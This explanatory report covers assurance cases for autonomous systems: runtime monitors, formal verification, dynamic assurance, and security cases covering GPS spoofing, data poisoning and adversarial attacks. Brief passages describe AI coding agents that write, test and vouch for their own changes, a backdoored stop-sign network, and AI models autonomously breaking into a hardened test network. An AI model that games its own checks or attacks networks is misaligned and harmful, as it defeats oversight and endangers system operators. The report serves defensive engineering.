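*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) applies model checking to an illustrative robot that patrols a nuclear store. A separate "safety wrapper" contains the safety rules and checks each command before it reaches the wheels. The robot normally patrols at full speed, slows down when radiation passes one threshold and stops when it passes a higher one. In the slow and stopped modes, the wrapper ignores the operator's commands.

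The model checker FDR4 went through the wrapper's 209 states and confirmed that the wrapper is deterministic and cannot get stuck. The team also wrote a check that each radiation reading leads to the right speed command. This check only rules out wrong commands, so a wrapper that froze after a dangerous reading would pass it. The proof that the wrapper can't get stuck rules out that failure, so an assurance case would need both results.

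A second tool, PRISM, calculates probabilities. If each of the robot's four moves carried a 1% risk of entering a forbidden zone (an invented figure), the risk for the whole patrol would be 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. The calculation is exact, but its result depends on how accurate the 1% figure is.

Engineers can also prove the wrong thing. One of the team's requirements is that warning-level radiation always triggers the slow mode, and the published formula for it is:

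P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 1 & sw = 1)]

F means "eventually", so the formula is true if the robot is certain to be in slow mode (sw = 1) at some point while radiation is at the warning level (rad = 1). A robot that ignored nine warnings and responded to the tenth would satisfy it. Model checking can also confirm only that the robot slows down, not that slowing down is a good idea. The team says that slowing down limits radiation exposure, but a slower robot spends longer near the source.

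The team's main contribution to assurance cases is a program that keeps the argument consistent with the proofs. Whenever an engineer saves a change to the list of properties, the program reruns PRISM and produces a new GSN argument. Each property becomes a goal, with its formula as context and PRISM's result as the solution. This avoids copying errors and out-of-date results, although engineers still have to link the FDR4 results by hand. The program can't detect a badly chosen formula, and the diagram would still show the goal as well supported.

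York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), which covers whole autonomous systems, would also require developers to argue that the formula captures the intent of the requirement, that the model represents the system and its surroundings well enough, and that the analysis is trustworthy. It advises using formal methods with caution, and only in combination with testing.

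### A monitor, a switch and a backup

In runtime assurance, developers accept that a complex function may misbehave and add a simpler, verified monitor that switches to a safe backup when a limit is near. The main standard for this is F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which the American standards body ASTM wrote with drones in mind.

In F3269, a complex function is anything that hasn't gone through aviation's usual assurance process, such as a neural network or a part made for cars. Four assured components surround it. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor checks for misbehaviour, a switch selects which commands reach the aircraft, and a recovery function takes over when necessary. All four must meet the DAL set by the safety assessment.

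The complex function can even be a person. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) gives the example of automatic ground collision avoidance, in which a pilot flies the aircraft and a simple automated system intervenes to stop it hitting the ground. The paper calls runtime assurance the most likely near-term way to certify advanced control systems, until engineers can prove properties of neural network controllers.

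The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches its limit. Suppose the delivery drone must stay within 10 m of its surveyed route, and its learned controller might let it drift sideways at up to 1.5 m/s. The backup takes 2 seconds to take over, and the drone then overshoots by another 1 m. The monitor must switch at:

10 − (1.5 × 2) − 1 = 6 m

ASTM calls the 10 m limit a predefined bound and the 6 m limit a trigger threshold. If the drone goes beyond 10 m, the runtime assurance system has failed, no matter how badly the learned controller behaved.

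The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If the position reading can be wrong by 1 m and the monitor checks only once a second, the threshold falls from 6 m to 3.5 m. If strong gusts double the drift to 3 m/s, it falls to 3 m even with perfect readings and constant checking. A lower threshold is safer but will interrupt many flights that would have been fine.

This is still a big improvement for whoever writes the assurance case. It is almost impossible to support the claim that the learned controller always steers correctly, but engineers can use physics and flight tests to investigate the claim that the drone never drifts faster than 1.5 m/s.

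Some designs adjust the complex function's commands instead of replacing them. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies one such method, control barrier functions, to the VISTA F-16 jet. A simple version for the drone might limit its outward speed, in metres per second, to half its remaining distance, in metres, from the 10 m boundary. It could then drift outward at up to 2 m/s when 6 m from the route, 1 m/s at 8 m, and not at all at 10 m. This is gentler than a sudden switch, but if the drone can't obey the limit immediately, its designers need a margin again.

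The backup must also be safe wherever the monitor might trigger it. Landing straight down, for example, may be safe over a field but very dangerous over a motorway. Under F3269, a condition counts as covered only if both the monitor and a recovery function can handle it.

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) warns developers not to treat the monitor as part of the AI function it checks, because both would then need the same level of assurance. If that level were low, nobody could rely on the monitor, and if it were high, developers would have to certify the complex function directly. Shared software can cause the same problem, because a fault in a program that prepares data for both the network and the monitor could disable both.

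### What the taxiing demonstration found

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a runtime assurance design that Collins Aerospace tried on a system that steers an aircraft along a runway, using Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. A neural network estimates the centreline's position from camera images, and three monitors estimate it by other means. One uses GPS, one detects the line with conventional image processing, and one calculates the aircraft's movement from its acceleration.

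A selector chooses the monitor with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager then orders the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the estimates time to improve, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway. Collins generated the selector and contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness, so formal verification supported the safety mechanism even though nobody could apply it to the whole network.

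To test the design, the team deliberately trained networks badly. One was trained only on morning pictures and then had to steer the aircraft at 4 pm, while another was trained only on afternoon pictures and had to steer at noon. The monitoring system intervened in both demonstrations and kept the aircraft safe.

This shows that the design can work, but it is weak evidence about how often it would. Cofer's slides give no success rate and no count of needless stops. The team also knew each network's defects in advance, whereas a certified system would have to cope with defects nobody had anticipated.

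If GPS, the preferred monitor, is accurate enough to check the network, the aircraft could perhaps steer by GPS without the network. The network is most useful when GPS is unavailable, but the remaining monitors are weaker. Fog could affect the image-processing monitor as well as the network. The acceleration-based monitor drifts, and a constant error of 0.01 m/s² would put its position estimate off by 2 m after 20 seconds. Cofer asks whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network.

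Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing has also tested experimental taxiing and runway safety systems on a Cessna Caravan, in a project with EASA to work out regulatory requirements.

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) describes a taxiing system with two networks, designed to avoid using the backup too often. One network is slightly biased on one side of the centreline, and the other makes large errors further out on the opposite side. When the active network performs poorly, the monitor first checks whether the other can do the job, and uses the backup only if neither can. Additional rules stop it from switching back and forth.

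The monitor chooses a network based on the conditions in which each one works well, and finding those conditions takes many simulation runs. Each run lasts about 3 minutes, so one simulator could complete only about 480 a day. Software by He and Schumann therefore concentrates on conditions near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour, where each run is more informative. If the simulator puts that boundary in the wrong place, the monitor may choose the wrong network.

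### SACE: a case for the whole system

Developers use SACE alongside their normal safety process, with AMLAS for any learned components. The examples in this table are invented for the drone:

| SACE stage | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Defines what the system does by itself, where, and in which scenarios | Daytime deliveries, including places where cranes may appear |
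| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Identifies decisions that could be dangerous in those scenarios | A person is below and the drone keeps descending |
| 3. Safe operating concept | Specifies behaviour that mitigates the hazards | The drone stops descending if anyone comes within 10 m |
| 4. Safety requirements | Divides that behaviour among the system's parts | A detection range for the camera and a response time for the motors |
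| 5. Design | Justifies the design at each level of detail | Reasons for keeping decision rules separate from the detector |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Manages new failures that the design could introduce | False reports of people keep the drone in the air |
| 7. Out-of-context operation | Keeps the system safe outside its design domain | A plan for sudden heavy rain |
| 8. Verification | Shows that the system meets its requirements | A proof about the landing rules and flight tests of stopping distance |

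In Stage 1, the developer must choose carefully how much detail to include. "Doors" may be too vague for an office robot, because lidar can fail to detect translucent ones. But if they describe every possible material, size and colour, there will be too many combinations to analyse.

In stage 2, developers compare what is there with what the system has detected, and consider each decision it could make. This distinguishes a robot that hits an object it never detected from one that detects the object and carries on anyway. Caution can also be dangerous. If a driverless car stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who isn't there, the car behind may run into it.

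### Leaving the design domain

SACE requires a separate argument that the system stays safe outside its operational design domain. The small drone case excluded heavy rain from that domain, but the weather may change halfway through a delivery. Under SACE, the operator must show that the drone can recognise the domain's boundary, cross it safely and minimise the risk outside it.

Recognising the boundary is hard because sensors are noisy and slow. Hawkins and colleagues recommend working within a smaller domain, much as the drone's monitor switched at 6 m to protect a 10 m limit. If the rain fluctuates around the limit, the drone could switch rapidly between modes. The operator could prevent this by making the drone treat the conditions as unsuitable for a minimum time.

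Changes of control at the boundary need their own analysis. Hawkins and colleagues describe a ship that can navigate by itself only in wide channels. Keeping the ship in control when the channel narrows is dangerous, but handing control back in open water may also be dangerous if the crew aren't ready.

The best response when a system leaves its operating domain depends on the system. An underwater vehicle that has sunk too deep can return to its domain by rising, but a car has no way to stop a storm that has put it outside its domain. Handing control to a person is often the obvious response, but it can be slow. Hawkins and colleagues cite evidence that drivers took around 35 seconds to regain stable steering control, during which a car at 30 m/s would travel more than a kilometre. People are also poor at monitoring a system that rarely requires intervention, and they get little practice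 at taking over.

SACE doesn't define "sufficiently safe". It considers one system at a time, so it would offer limited help with repeated accidents like those at Pendleton and Tolleson. Its activities also stop before the system enters service.

### Measuring confidence during a journey

A dynamic assurance case continues after that point, with operating data used to check whether its claims still hold. Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai, who work for the contractor KBR at NASA's Ames Research Center, have developed the idea in several studies of aircraft taxiing.

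*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) measures confidence in the claim that an aircraft is within 2 m of the runway centreline. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, but the true position is uncertain. The paper therefore divides the runway's width into nine bands and calculates the probability that the aircraft is in each one. The "assurance measure" is the sum of the probabilities for the seven bands within the 2 m limit.

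The calculation uses a dynamic Bayesian network, a probability model that updates its estimates over time. It combines the neural network's latest estimates, the previous position, the current picture and a check for unusual pictures. It also predicts up to six steps, or about 2 seconds, ahead. If the probability of being outside the limit reaches 30%, the claim no longer holds. The system turns the measure into a command to continue, slow down or stop.

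The researchers tested the method in a flight simulator, where they knew the aircraft's true position. The table shows how often the taxiing system and the probability model correctly classified the aircraft as inside or outside the limit. The first three rows give results for one neural network and the last two for another.

| Test conditions | Taxiing system: inside | Taxiing system: outside | Probability model: inside | Probability model: outside |
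|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, 7:30 am | 85% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear, 10:15 am | 83% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Overcast, 7:30 am | 87% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Overcast, 12:15 pm | 100% | 1% | 80% | 99% |
| Clear, 11:45 am | 100% | 20% | 98% | 80% |

In overcast weather at 12:15 pm, the taxiing system missed 99% of the cases in which the aircraft was outside the limit. The probability model caught 99% of these cases but raised false alarms in 20% of the safe ones. In clear weather at 11:45 am, the probability model still missed a fifth of the violations, which would be too many for a monitor that had to prevent accidents alone.

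The 30% threshold also has a problem. The researchers say that when the readings are unlike the data used to build the model, it spreads probability evenly over the nine bands. They consider this an advantage because the model avoids giving a confident estimate of a position it can't determine. But only two of the nine bands are outside the limit, so the probability of being outside would be 2/9, or about 22%, which is below the threshold. The claim would therefore still hold when the model's output gave no information about the aircraft's position, and the aircraft might carry on unless another rule stopped it.

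The model is also partly learned, since it uses 280 decision trees trained on runway pictures. Asaadi and colleagues argue that it is simple enough to inspect and formally verify, but leave the reliability of its software for future work. Without that work, the model would be hard to accept as the highly assured monitor that F3269 requires.

### Updating the risk between journeys

The assurance measure can stop an aircraft within seconds, but other problems develop over months. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) discusses "practical drift", in which operators gradually relax safety measures to improve performance. If no accident follows, the change looks harmless even though the risk has risen.

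One approach is to attach safety indicators to the claims in the assurance case. An indicator combines something measurable with a threshold and a period, such as "no more than 2 failures in 10 taxi operations". In one example, a safeguard disconnects the learned vision system when that system performs badly. The safeguard worked in 24 of 32 tests before approval, so the initial estimate of its reliability is 0.75.

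Suppose an airport wants aircraft to clear the runway faster, so the operator allows larger errors before the safeguard acts. In the next 10 operations, it meets its original requirement only 6 times. The update rule is:

new estimate = (s + y) / (t + n)

Here s is the number of successes in t tests, and y is the number of successes in n operations. The new estimate is (24 + 6) / (32 + 10), or about 0.714. This rule comes from Bayesian statistics and uses a beta distribution to represent the uncertainty about the true success rate.

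Denney and Pai then put the new figure into a model of how accidents happen, so the estimated risk can change without an accident. They also raise the estimated chance of obscured runway markings from 5% to 6.7%, because the four failures imply that the markings were obscured at least that often. The probability of running off the side of the runway rises from about 16 to 24 in a million. The official risk category is still "low", but the new risk is 1.49 times the old. If the operator also delays emergency braking, the probability reaches about 240 in a million, 15 times the original figure, and breaks the safety target.

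These figures are illustrative, and they show how little can be learned from 10 operations. A safeguard whose true success rate was still exactly 75% would break the "no more than 2 failures" limit about 47% of the time, and would fail four or more times about 22% of the time. An operator that investigated every breach would have many false alarms, so a real indicator would need a longer period.

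The update rule can also react too slowly. It treats the 32 tests and the 10 operations as evidence about the same safeguard, even though the operator changed how the safeguard works in between. The estimated success rate would be 60% from the operations alone, but the older tests raise it to 71%. An operator that has deliberately changed a safeguard should probably give the old tests less weight or start again.

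### When the system changes faster than the case

People must still revise the argument when these methods are used. Suppose reviewing the drone's assurance case takes ten working days and the developer releases new software every five. By the time reviewers approve one version, the developer has released two more. Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023) point out in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* that some systems may also change their own functions during operation, and they argue for certification that continues at runtime.

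AI coding tools make the problem worse. In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) notes that AI agents can produce code, tests and explanations faster than people can review them. If the same agent writes a change, tests it and declares the tests sufficient, the reviewer has little independent evidence. Dykstra recommends checks that the agent can't alter, such as an existing set of tests or a separate analysis tool.

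Dykstra also proposes measuring "invalidation latency", essentially the delay between a change and recognising that old evidence no longer applies. At Tolleson, the obstacle map had been out of date for at least 1 hour and 49 minutes when the first drone hit the crane. Speeding up the annual review of the assurance case would not have helped, but a daily inspection of the route might have.

Automation can shorten the delay. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose labels that connect each claim to its evidence and to monitors on the running system. If a monitor detects a broken assumption, the software would reopen the affected claim. After an update, it would classify claims as valid, invalid or uncertain, and engineers would start with those that matter most for safety or take the least work to recheck. So far, the team has built only the part that works before deployment.

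Runtime assurance can also help certification keep up with software changes, because a well-designed monitor can protect against many versions of the same complex function. ASTM says its 2021 revision allows developers to upgrade the complex function after certification while minimising changes to the approval. But the monitor's assumptions must still hold. If a new controller lets the drone drift at 3 m/s instead of 1.5, a monitor that switches at 6 m will act too late, even if the monitor itself is unchanged.

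An operator could therefore test every new controller for its maximum drift before release, which is much quicker than reviewing the whole case. Dykstra would also reduce a system's authority when the evidence for it weakens, under rules people set in advance. A drone whose latest update had not yet passed the drift test might fly only over empty fields, or stay on the ground.

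## How can security be argued against an adversary who adapts?

The designs in the last section protect the drone against drifting sensors, bad weather and badly trained networks. Unlike these hazards, an attacker chooses when to act, so much of the evidence behind a safety claim loses its value.

Suppose the drone's satellite receiver and its backup camera each fail on one flight in 1,000, for unrelated reasons. Both will fail together about once in a million flights. An attacker who wants a crash will disable both on the same flight, so the one-in-a-million figure does not measure the risk of an attack.

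Past frequency is also a poor guide, because forged navigation signals arrive when somebody has a motive and a transmitter. If they arrived at a steady random rate instead, an operator that had flown 100,000 deliveries without meeting one could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 1 in 33,000 flights. But the rate could be zero for years and then rise to one a day once a thief realises that the parcels are worth stealing.

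Attackers can also try again. If a defence stops 99% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

Finally, a security case is risky to share. Safety cases generally improve when more people read them, but a list of attack paths that shows which ones the operator has accepted would be very useful to an attacker.

### From assets to evidence

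*Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (Mohamad, 2021) describes CASCADE, a method that researchers in Gothenburg developed with Volvo Trucks. CASCADE builds a GSN argument starting from a system's assets, the things somebody might want to attack. The worked example is a car's headlamp system, taken from the automotive security standard ISO/SAE 21434.

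1. Top claim: The headlamp system is acceptably secure. A context sets its boundary, and an assumption states that nobody can physically tamper with it.
2. Assets: The author lists what an attacker might target, here the firmware and the messages on the car's internal network, and traces where each asset sits, moves and gets used.
3. Security goals: For each asset, the author decides whether confidentiality, integrity or availability matters. Damage scenarios, such as the headlamps going out during night driving, help to show whether a goal is missing.
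4. Threat scenarios: The author asks how somebody could defeat each goal, for example by forging the "lamp request" signal. A checklist such as STRIDE helps. Its six headings are spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.
5. Attack paths: Each threat needs a route, such as breaking into the navigation unit through its mobile phone connection.
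6. Risk treatment and requirements: The company accepts, reduces or transfers each risk. If it reduces the risk, the author writes requirements precise enough to test, such as checking that incoming data come from a valid sender.
7. Evidence: Test and verification reports support the requirements.

CASCADE adds two kinds of claim about the case itself. The case's author adds a completeness claim (that nothing relevant is missing) each time they split a claim, and a confidence claim (that the evidence is good enough) wherever they use evidence. Both need their own support, much like the side claims in Assurance 2.0. A separate "generic sub-case" holds arguments about the whole company, so product teams don't have to repeat them.

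One step in the headlamp example doesn't follow. The claim that an attacker cannot compromise the navigation unit by phone rests on a subclaim that the risk of this is reduced, but an attack can still be possible when its risk is reduced. If the company had accepted the risk, the argument could have ended there, with the claim above still saying "not possible". It would be more accurate to claim that the attack takes at least a stated amount of effort, though such claims go out of date.

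The generic sub-case also has weak evidence. The claim that the company has a "security aware culture" is supported by records of a mandatory course and training for new staff. A company with a terrible security culture could easily produce the same records.

### A forged navigation signal

Ordinary civilian GPS signals carry no proof of who sent them, so a transmitter on the ground can imitate the satellites. In 2012 a University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys used forged signals to mislead a small helicopter drone in a demonstration in New Mexico. The following example, with invented details, shows how an author might treat this threat for the delivery drone, which has to stay within 10 m of its surveyed route.

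| Step | Entry in the drone's case |
|---|---|
| Top claim | No outsider can steer the drone more than 10 m from its route |
| Asset | The drone's estimate of its own position |
| Security goal | The estimate keeps its integrity (a second goal would cover availability) |
| Damage scenario | The drone drifts over a motorway while its estimate shows it on course |
| Threat scenario | Somebody transmits forged satellite signals near the route |
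| Attack paths | A sudden false jump, a slow false drift, or a rebroadcast of genuine signals |
| Requirement | The drone stops using satellite positions if they disagree with an independent estimate by more than 3 m |
| Control | Software compares satellite positions with the drone's motion sensors |
| Evidence | Trials in which a test team forges signals inside a shielded hall |

This control works well against a sudden jump but less well against the slow drift. The motion sensors, like the acceleration-based monitor in the taxiing demonstration, could be 2 m out after 20 seconds, so suppose the software restarts the comparison from the satellite position at that interval. Allowing another 1 m for ordinary satellite error gives the 3 m threshold, and a lower one would cause many false alarms. A forged position that drifts sideways at 0.1 m/s moves only 2 m in each 20-second period, so it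 would often pass the check. After 100 seconds, the drone would be 10 m off its route.

The runtime monitor from the last section wouldn't help, because it reads the same forged position as the controller. Engineers could have designed it correctly for gusts and software faults and still missed this attack.

The operator could add a camera that compares the ground below with stored pictures. Its error doesn't build up over time, so it should catch the slow drift, at least in daylight and over ground with recognisable features. The stored pictures then become an asset that somebody might alter, so the author has to go back to step 2. The operator could also use Galileo, the European satellite system, which now lets receivers check that navigation messages are genuine. This defeats forged messages, but an attacker can still mislead a receiver by recording genuine messages and replaying them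 with a delay.

Rouff and Watkins say an autonomous system needs, among other things, to be able to detect an attack. The drone also needs another way to reach a safe landing place once it stops using satellite positions. Otherwise, an attacker who can't steer it can still force it down.

The evidence also has to come from testers who are trying to defeat the check. A thousand ordinary flights without a disagreement between the sensors would score 0 on the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure, because the result would be the same whether or not the check worked against forgery. Trials with sudden jumps support only the claim about sudden jumps. The test team should know about the 3 m threshold and try to stay under it, as a competent attacker would.

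### What one expert at Volvo Trucks could judge

Mohamad evaluated CASCADE with a security expert from Volvo Trucks' cybersecurity team. They met several times during the method's development, and the expert assessed the finished version in a final session, using the headlamp example. The company's existing work closely matched the method's blocks. Volvo Trucks already identified assets and security goals, applied STRIDE from the top down, and then searched for attack paths from the bottom up with a library that included radio links, diagnostic sockets, lasers and ultrasound.

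The discussion also produced requirements for the method. The company wanted the case to cover production, servicing and scrapping as well as design, and to stay up to date throughout a vehicle's life. CASCADE doesn't cover keeping the case up to date, which Mohamad left for future work.

This is reasonable evidence that the company could use CASCADE without reorganising itself, but much weaker evidence that the resulting cases are good. The expert had helped to shape the method, the example was a small one from a standard, and nobody attacked a headlamp to check whether the case had missed a route of attack. The conclusion that CASCADE could scale to a whole truck also goes well beyond what one worked example supports.

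The evaluation was typical of the field at the time. *Security Assurance Cases* (Mohamad, Steghöfer and Scandariato, 2021) reviewed research up to January 2019, narrowing 8,440 search results to 51 papers. Many of the papers explained why security cases would be useful, but practitioners could find little concrete help with building or maintaining one. The existing methods lacked validation and tools.

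Later work has filled some of these gaps. Mohamad (2023), in *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains*, reports a case study in the medical field which found that CASCADE had benefits but needed adapting. The same thesis describes a machine-learning model that picks out security-related requirements from regulatory documents, and focus groups that found deficiencies in how companies manage their security evidence and some tasks that software could take over. These results should make cases less work to write. A harder study would compare similar products with and without a security case, and count how often the same attackers got in.

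### Attacks on a learned component

The training pictures and weights of a network such as the drone's person detector are assets that ordinary software doesn't have. The network also has a new weakness, because an attacker can change what the camera captures without touching the drone. The assurance case needs a separate claim for each of three threats.

| Threat | Claim for the person detector | Evidence that would support it |
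|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs | Nobody can hide a person from the detector with a printed or worn pattern | Attacks by a test team that knows the network, and proofs about small changes to a picture |
| Poisoned data | No outsider has added or relabelled training pictures | Records of where each picture came from, tamper-evident storage and audits of labels |
| Model theft | Nobody can copy the network from a drone they have got hold of | Encrypted storage, and failed attempts by a test team to extract the weights |

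Tools such as Marabou can sometimes prove that a network's answer for a particular picture will stay the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a given amount. This is strong evidence, but only for the pictures tested and that kind of change. A patterned blanket changes a few hundred pixels a great deal, so the proof doesn't cover it.

Defences that pass tests against known attacks have often failed against new ones. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and three colleagues got past all 13 published defences they examined by designing an attack for each. Many of the original researchers had already tried attacks tailored to their own defences, but those attacks weren't good enough. A claim that the detector resists today's published attacks is easy to support but gives little assurance against new ones. The drone would be safer with a second way of finding people, such as a heat sensor, so that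 a pattern that fools the camera wouldn't be enough to fool the drone.

Poisoned training data is hard to detect by testing. In 2017, researchers at New York University trained a network that read ordinary stop signs correctly but misread stop signs with a small sticker as speed-limit signs. The network's test score looked normal because no test picture had the sticker. A high test score for the person detector would therefore be almost useless as evidence that its training data had not been poisoned.

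Audits can easily miss planted data. If an attacker has slipped 50 pictures into a set of 100,000 and the developer checks 1,000 at random, the sample has about a 60% chance of containing none of the 50. Even if one turns up, the checker has to notice something odd about it. Good records of the pictures' sources are probably better evidence, because they let the developer discard everything from a doubtful source.

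Model theft is a security problem as well as a commercial one, because an attacker with a stolen copy can privately test as many patterns as it takes to find one that works. The headlamp example's assumption of physical protection would be a bad one for delivery drones, which fly over strangers' gardens and sometimes crash in them. The author should assume that somebody will eventually take one apart. Encryption may keep the weights secret, but an attacker could train a similar network on similar pictures, and patterns that fool one network often fool another. The claim about altered inputs therefore shouldn't depend on the claim about theft.

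### What the rules require

Aviation's security standards come in matching pairs, one from EUROCAE and one from the American body RTCA. The first pair, ED-202A and DO-326A, set out the security process for certifying an aircraft. EUROCAE's *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2024), numbered ED-202B, replaced ED-202A, and RTCA's equivalent is DO-326B. ED-202B lists the data and objectives an applicant needs to address "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction", and improves the guidance on working out what a change to the aircraft affects. The better guidance should matter for drones, which get frequent software updates.

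The second pair, ED-203A and DO-356A, supplies methods for that process. A change to ED-203A was in draft with a target of September 2025, according to EUROCAE's *ED-202B DO-326B Airworthiness Security*. In July, *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published* (Papageorgiou, 2026) reported that EUROCAE had published answers to common industry questions about using ED-203A with the newer ED-202B. A third pair, ED-204A and DO-355A, covers an aircraft's life after approval, from operation and maintenance to decommissioning. An organisation that subcontracts this work stays responsible for security, according to the scope statement on GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards.

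These standards deal only with security that could affect the safety of the aircraft. They would not cover someone stealing customers' addresses from the drone operator or physically attacking the drone, for example with a brick. Makers of small aircraft have a simpler ASTM practice, iTeh's *Standard Practice for Protection of Aircraft Systems from Intentional Unauthorized Electronic Interactions*, which covers threats, security measures, risk assessment and documentation. They have to ask their regulator whether it accepts the practice.

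A well-designed aircraft can still be at risk from the company that runs it. The EU's Part-IS rules therefore require aviation organisations to run an information security management system. The rules consist of two regulations, which took effect in October 2025 and February 2026 (Akyurek, Jones Day). *Part-IS is now fully applicable* (Papageorgiou, 2026) lists air operators, maintenance companies, air traffic services and training organisations among those covered. Meeting other aviation security rules doesn't automatically satisfy Part-IS, according to EASA, and a regulator checks compliance. Most of the resulting evidence belongs in CASCADE's generic sub-case.

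None of these aviation rules is built around an assurance case, but in the car industry, ISO/SAE 21434 explicitly requires a cybersecurity case. This is an argument that the vehicle or part is secure, supported by the documents the standard requires developers to produce. CASCADE predates the final standard, and Mohamad worked from a draft.

UN Regulation 155 gives carmakers a legal reason to do this work, and has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024. An authority first certifies the manufacturer's security management, for up to three years, and then approves each type of vehicle. The manufacturer has to assess risks, test its defences, watch for new attacks and report on them at least once a year. A cybersecurity case is a convenient way to organise the evidence, though the regulation doesn't require one.

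Its annex of threats includes forged satellite navigation messages. The matching defence requires the vehicle to verify the authenticity and integrity of the messages it receives. A car that relies on ordinary GPS can't do this directly, so its manufacturer has to argue that comparisons with wheel sensors, cameras or maps achieve the same thing. This is the same argument as in the drone's assurance case, and it has the same slow-drift problem.

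### Claims about effort expire

Very few attacks are impossible, so most security cases depend on claims that an attack is too difficult to be worth attempting. ISO/SAE 21434 includes an example scale that makes such claims explicit. An analyst gives points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment that an attack requires. A total of up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

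Suppose the drone operator uses this scale to rate an attack in which someone breaks into its office network and alters the flight plans. The second column shows the original rating, and the third differs only in the time.

| Factor | Original rating | If the attack takes less than a day |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to six months: 17 | Up to one day: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 |
| Inside knowledge | Restricted: 3 | Restricted: 3 |
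| Opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 27 (very low feasibility) | 10 (high feasibility) |

The network is the same in both columns, and nobody has touched the drone. The operator's argument fails because somebody elsewhere has found a faster way to do the work.

The scale also shows when publishing the case would be dangerous. Strictly confidential knowledge is worth 11 points and public knowledge none, so a leak alone can move an attack from "low" to "high". In the nineteenth century, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. An author can apply the same test by rescoring every attack with inside knowledge set to zero. If the ratings hold up, the operator can show the case to more reviewers. Otherwise, the case relies on a secret that former employees know. Either way,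 the operator can publish an outline of the argument and share the list of accepted risks only with the regulator.

### What AI models did to a hardened network

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives strong reason to doubt estimates that breaking into a well-defended network takes six months of expert work, which would have been plausible until recently. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, its hardest so far, and had three OpenAI models try to break into it without human help. The designers had deliberately left a weak route in earlier test networks, but not in this one.

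| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The network took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a design review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In April, AISI reported that the best model at the time had finished an easier, weakly defended network in only 3 of 10 attempts.

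The test conditions favoured the models in several ways, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out:

- OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off.
- The network had automated defences but no security team watching for intruders.
- A setup error gave the models more internal access than AISI had intended, so they effectively started with a foothold, although they had no passwords.
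- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users.

AISI considers the results "a floor, not a ceiling". The models had no internet access and no real users to trick, both of which worked against them.

Twelve successes in twelve runs give 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is at least 78% on this network under these conditions. They don't establish its success rate on the drone operator's network, which might be better or worse defended. In an assurance case, the result is an undercutting defeater. If the operator's evidence is that human experts tried for two weeks to get in and failed, a reviewer can no longer infer from it that an attacker would need months.

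Other evidence suggests that some effort claims still hold. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the model on real software and hardware. Its success rate was 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenges at the top difficulty level. An assurance case for a very well-protected component may therefore hold for longer than one for an ordinary office network.

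It is also unclear how quickly real attackers will get these abilities, since OpenAI restricts what the public version will do. Those restrictions don't apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In 2025 such models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones at these tasks. AISI has since measured a smaller gap, though it cautions that open-weight models may take longer to match the latest jumps in ability. An assurance case can therefore probably rely on a company's safeguards for months rather than years.

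Real-world attacks have changed too. In September, attacks had not yet risen to match the surge in software fixes (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By late November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses involved was new. Earlier that month, the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, had warned about vulnerabilities that organisations have "tolerated for far too long" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*).

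In a security case, those tolerated vulnerabilities are the risks marked "accepted", often because exploiting them seemed too tedious. These are the first risks to reassess. Each remaining claim about how much effort an attack takes should have an expiry date and a list of events that would invalidate it sooner, such as a new model passing a test that earlier ones failed.

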